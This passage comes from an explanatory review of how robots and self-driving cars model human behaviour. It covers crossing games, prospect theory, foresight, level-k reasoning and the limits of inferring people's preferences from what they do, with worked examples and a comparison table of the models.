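Pustilnik and Borrelli tested this in a simulation of a person and a robot carrying a 3-metre load past obstacles. The person followed a set path with random variations and never reacted to the robot. The researchers ran 200 trials for each value of α.

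| Person's share of responsibility (α) | Trials that avoided the obstacles | Robot's average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 3.76 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 73% | 3.77 m/s² |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 3.98 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 4.07 m/s² |

The first three success rates are too close to tell apart, but equal sharing was clearly worse. When the robot took more responsibility, it also used slightly less effort, reacting earlier instead of waiting for help that did not come. Even the best setting failed in a quarter of the trials, so the method does not guarantee safety. The simulated robot could also move twice as fast as the person and accelerate five times as hard, an advantage that a self-driving car would not have over another car.

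In traffic, the car controls only its own share of the work. If the car and the driver each leave 95% of the work to the other, they move 0.2 metres in total and collide. If each takes on 95%, they move 3.8 metres, which is wasteful but safe. A car that doesn't know the driver's share should therefore err towards doing too much. But over many encounters, drivers may learn that such cars always make room, and may stop making room themselves. The car's extra caution would then no longer provide a margin of safety.

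## Road crossings, gambles and limited foresight: how well the human models predict people

Most of the traffic methods in the previous section assume that drivers play a Nash equilibrium. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested this assumption with 32 pairs of people. In each pair, one person drove a car simulator and the other stood in a room with a virtual street projected onto the floor and walls. The two simulators were linked, so each person could see what the other did.

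Each pair met 40 times, half at a zebra crossing and half on an unmarked stretch of road. The gap between the car and the crossing varied from 3 to 7 seconds of driving. The researchers asked both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe, and reminded drivers that pedestrians have priority at a zebra crossing. At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first when the gap was long, and 9 of the 32 went first every time. On the unmarked road, very few went first at the shortest gap, and three pedestrians never went first there at any gap.

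### Two ways to solve the same crossing

The researchers compared five models of who goes first. One, a *logit model*, contains no game and predicts the pedestrian's choice from the type of crossing, the time gap and how long the pedestrian has waited. The other four paired each of two payoff tables with each of two ways to solve the game. One table came from earlier work, and the researchers wrote the other to account for who has priority.

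The first way to solve the game is the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their options. A made-up zebra crossing shows an odd feature of this solution. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff, then the driver's.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −2, −4 | 3, 0 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

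In the mixed equilibrium, the driver goes 60% of the time and the pedestrian crosses 20% of the time, even though the driver gains less by going first and loses more if both go. Each player's probability of going must leave the other indifferent between going and waiting, so it depends only on the other's payoffs.

The second way is the *dual accumulator*, a model of deliberation from psychology. Both players start undecided. At each step, they work out what each action is worth given what the other currently seems likely to do, then update their own probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. With β = 1 and a full update at every step, the example develops like this:

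| Step | Pedestrian crosses | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 18% |
| 2 | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% |
| End | 95% | 2% |

In the experiment, the dual accumulator with the new payoff table predicted the outcomes best. Its typical error was lower than that of the older payoff table with the mixed equilibrium, by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% on the unmarked road. The logit model came second. The method of solving the game made a large difference on the unmarked road, where the new payoff table gave the best predictions with the accumulator and the worst with the mixed equilibrium.

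Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users do not play the Nash equilibrium. They tested only the mixed equilibrium, so their results support only the narrower claim that road users do not play that one. The game in the example also has an equilibrium in which the pedestrian always crosses and the driver always waits, and nine pairs did exactly this at the zebra crossing. A model in which people use priority rules to judge which equilibrium to expect might have predicted behaviour much better.

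The accumulator is also closer to a utility-based account than it looks. When the values in this version stop changing, each player is following the Boltzmann rule and correctly predicting the other's probabilities, which game theorists call a *logit quantal response equilibrium*. The accumulator adds the deliberation that leads there, but the evidence for that deliberation is weak. The number of steps it needed correlated at only 0.21 with the time pedestrians took to start crossing, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation.

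Other models focus on timing. In an *evidence accumulation* model, a person acts once noisy information from the senses has built up to a threshold. If a wide gap in traffic provides evidence twice as fast as a narrow one, for example, the person decides in about half the time. According to Kalantari and colleagues, researchers have used such models for drivers turning across traffic and pedestrians deciding when to cross. The models describe a single decision in detail, but most cannot represent how the other road user will react.

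### A sure $100 or a probable $130

All these models of crossing assume that people weigh each outcome by its actual probability. But many people prefer a sure $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble pays $104 on average. A Boltzmann-rational person would choose the gamble at least half the time, whatever the value of β.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give robots a model that can explain this choice. *Cumulative prospect theory* transforms both the rewards and the probabilities:

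v(R) = Rᵃ for a gain, and −λ(−R)ᵃ for a loss

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

If a is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. If c is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Both a and c can differ between gains and losses. With more than two outcomes, the weighting function w applies to running totals of the probabilities, which is why the theory is called cumulative.

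If a = 0.9 and c = 0.6, the sure $100 has a perceived value of 100^0.9, or about 63. The 80% chance of $130 feels like a 60% chance, so the gamble has a perceived value of 0.60 × 130^0.9, or about 48. The Boltzmann rule then uses these perceived values to predict the choice. With β = 0.1, the person has an 82% chance of taking the sure $100, compared with 40% if the rule uses the true expected values.

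Kwon and colleagues first asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant paying a late fee, and accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Most people chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although stopping was the worse choice at 5%. With c = 0.6, a driver treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%, so a ticket that costs $25 on average seems to cost $67.

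Prospect theory matched people's choices much better than the Boltzmann model at 5%, and the two did equally well at 95%. This is weaker support for prospect theory than it seems, because the theory has six adjustable parameters, including β, and the Boltzmann model has one. Six parameters can reproduce almost any split between two actions. The experiment shows that most people chose the worse action, but it doesn't show that prospect theory correctly explains why. Kwon and colleagues warn that their model could overfit with too little data.

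### Which cup to reach for

The researchers then tested whether a robot that predicts people better is also a better partner. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with the robot in the laboratory, and 75% of trials ended with the stable tower. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable tower, so a robot using it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the robot reached for a different cup, teams finished significantly faster, and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants felt that they worked more efficiently with this robot, though their preference for it was only marginally significant (p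 < 0.07).

The parameter values that fit the $100 choice do not fit the choice between towers. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.6, a 20% chance feels like 26%. The unstable tower then has a perceived value of 17.2 and the stable one 14.8, so the model predicts that the person will gamble. Lowering a to 0.7 reverses the prediction, because the unstable tower's value falls to 6.8 and the stable one's to 8.1. A robot therefore needs data on people's choices in the same task, or in similar ones, to set a and c. It also has to know the odds and rewards that the person faces.

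### How far ahead people look

Crossing a road or stacking a cup can be modelled as a single choice, but in longer tasks people also differ in how much weight they give to the future. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives each player in an inverse game its own discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, a cost five steps ahead keeps 59% of its weight, and at γ = 0.5 it keeps 3%. A far-sighted driver slows down well before an intersection, while a short-sighted one brakes late. A robot that expects everyone to slow early may take evasive action when a driver brakes late, which creates a risk of its own.

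The method infers γ together with the other unknown parts of each player's costs. In tests that included recordings of people walking, cycling and driving, it reduced the error in modelled paths by 33% on average compared with existing inverse-game methods. It still assumes that the players reach an equilibrium. A driver who brakes late could also, for example, be looking far ahead but not mind braking hard.

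### Limited reasoning about the other player

People may also fail to reach an equilibrium because they reason only a few steps about each other. Lazarski and Fisac's robot used a level-k model of this limited reasoning, in which each player responds to a player who reasons one level lower, to interpret how people placed blocks. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, instead try to estimate a person's level while the person and the robot control the same machine.

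The earlier example of a handle on a line shows how the levels arise. Suppose both players share a cost of 3x² plus the square of each player's force. A person who ignores the robot uses a gain of 1.73. The robot's best response to this is 1.27, the person's best response to that is 1.23, and both soon settle at 1.22. People on the first two levels are easy to tell apart, but everyone above them pushes almost equally hard. Estimating a person's level is useful only where different levels lead to visibly different behaviour.

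Before the interaction, the method computes five levels of human policy and a robot response to each. It then repeats four steps, up to 17 times a second:

1. It simulates how the machine would have moved over the last interval if the person had been on each level.
2. It measures how far each simulated path is from the real one, and adds this to a running total Rⱼ for level j. A forgetting factor can reduce the influence of old errors.
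3. It gives level j a probability proportional to exp(−β × Rⱼ).
4. It chooses the robot's next action to minimise the expected cost over all five levels.

If only two levels were possible, with total errors of 0.5 and 2, the first would have a probability of 86% at β = 1.2. The robot needs to observe only the machine's motion and its own input, so it doesn't need a sensor for the person's force.

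Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested this entirely in simulation, on a standard control problem and on a robot arm with two joints. The simulated person drew a new level at each interval from a fixed distribution, and the robot had to estimate that distribution. In the control problem, when the person spent 56% of the time at level 3, the robot's estimate was 55% to 56% after eight seconds. The estimates were less accurate for the arm. When the person spent 83% of the time at level 3, the robot's estimate was only 36% after a minute, although it still rated level 3 the most probable.

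The robot's total cost in the control problem was 40% lower than when it used the stored response to the most probable level, and 28% lower than when it averaged all the stored responses. The robot did far less work than with either alternative, while the person did 4% to 8% more. All three methods used the same estimates, so the reduction comes from how the robot chose its action. The comparison doesn't show whether knowing the person's level helps, because it didn't include a robot that ignores levels.

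Every simulated person also used policies from the robot's list. A real person whose behaviour is not on the list would still appear as some mixture of the five levels. The researchers set the forgetting factor so that nothing was forgotten, and did not test a person whose way of reasoning changes over time. They also assumed the robot knew the person's goal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want

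That last assumption avoids a difficult problem, which is that different accounts of what people want can predict the same choice. Prospect theory treats the people who built the stable tower as wanting points and misjudging risk. But if they dislike a collapse as much as losing 2 points, the unstable tower is worth only 21 − 0.8 × 2 = 19.4 to them, and the stable tower is the better choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument:

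1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns a reward function into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, so behaviour = p(R).
2. A robot can observe only behaviour. Suppose it even knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces exactly this behaviour. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always acts in the same way.
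4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all.

For example, at least four accounts fit a cook who always makes soup:

| How the cook chooses | What the cook wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Likes soup |
| Picks the worst action | Hates soup |
| Follows a fixed habit | Wants nothing |
| Thinks only about the next move | Values each move in the recipe for its own sake |

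This problem is deeper than the ambiguity on the gravel track, where the observer could learn more by seeing the driver meet a car that behaved differently. Here the robot already knows what the cook would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. Whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

Choosing the simplest account doesn't reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. With a little extra code, any such program also produces the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit account adds only a line or two to that shortest behaviour program, so it is about as simple as an account can be. The soup-hater and soup-lover accounts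 are about equally simple, because they differ only by two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function.

The true account is probably longer, because it has to include the details of people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with examples but present it as a conjecture. The problem of the two minus signs does not depend on this conjecture, and a robot that mistakes a person's reward function for its opposite would do great harm.

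### Extra assumptions and other evidence

People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the soup-hater. The Boltzmann rule is a much stronger assumption of this kind.

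Once a designer has fixed a model of how people choose, more data helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of ways to infer preferences and beliefs, describes a 2022 proof about learning from people in several environments. If the environments differ enough, what a robot learns in them also works in new ones, even if it never identifies the exact reward function.

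A robot can also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would need to know what the variables stood for. That is much harder to work out for a human brain.

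Another approach is to combine demonstrations made under different conditions. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may tilt it because they are thinking about the route, and the robot may conclude that they don't care about spills. If the robot then asks about spills, the next demonstration will probably be more careful. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that both demonstrations come from the same reward function, but with different levels of reliability for each feature of the task, so the careful demonstration can correct the careless one. This still assumes that a question changes people's attention but not their preferences.

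### When mistakes are informative

If the robot knows how a person errs, the errors can be useful. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, creating each kind by changing part of the Bellman equation. For example, optimistic people overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and short-sighted people ignore distant rewards.

In small random problems, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting at which behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a version of prospect theory that changes only the rewards. The robot knew exactly which bias each simulated person had and how strong it was.

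Mistakes help an observer distinguish between people with different goals who would otherwise act alike. Suppose person A values two options at 1 and 0, and person B values them at 3 and 0. If both are perfectly rational, they always choose the first option, so the observer can't tell them apart. With β = 1, A chooses the second option 27% of the time and B chooses it 5% of the time. If the observer initially considers A and B equally likely, seeing this mistake once raises the probability that the person is A to 85%.

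The effect also appeared in a simulated merge with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the probability that the robot assigned to the true reward function typically stayed at 25%, no better than a guess, but it rose to 50% when the driver planned only three steps ahead. The far-sighted driver always merged between the other cars, but the short-sighted one left the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed.

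The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its beliefs were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The robot then concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much. It can't detect this mistake from the reward it infers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined when the human model is wrong, but may not be the person's real one.

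An approximate model of a person's bias may be enough. In many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This held even when the robot assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this with people.

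Their result shows how much it helps to know the planner, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that knowledge. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers don't know a real person's true reward function and so can't check an inference against it. Knowledge of the planner can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes that the way they choose stays the same.

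### The models side by side

The table includes two models from earlier sections, the pedagogic person and imitation of recorded behaviour.

| Human model | What it assumes | Data it needs | What it predicts well | How it fails when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Each player responds best to the others | Every player's rewards | Where pairs joined by springs settle after practice | Expects a different equilibrium from the one people play |
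| **Boltzmann rationality** | People choose by value, with random error | Rewards, plus choices to set β | Choices in which one option is clearly better | Takes a consistent mistake for a preference |
| **Dual accumulator** | Players revise their choices as they think about each other | Payoffs and repeated encounters | Who goes first at a crossing | Gives a poor guide to when people will act |
| **Evidence accumulation** | People act once noisy evidence reaches a threshold | Choices and their timing | When one person will cross or turn | Misses how the other person will react |
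| **Prospect theory** | People distort rewards and probabilities | Known odds and rewards, plus choices in similar tasks | Safe choices between options of similar value | Overfits, or takes dislike of an outcome for dislike of risk |
| **Individual foresight** | People discount the future at different rates | Recorded paths of all players | Paths of people walking, cycling and driving | Confuses short-sightedness with different priorities |
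| **Level-k reasoning** | People reason a few steps about each other | The goal, and a policy for each level | Simulated partners who use the listed policies | Describes an unlisted behaviour as a mixture of levels |
| **Pedagogic person** | People choose actions to inform the robot | Possible goals and the robot's belief | Some people who know they are teaching | Sees signals in ordinary actions |
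| **Imitation** | People will act as they did in recordings | Many recordings of the same task | The next action in a familiar situation | Builds up errors in unfamiliar situations |
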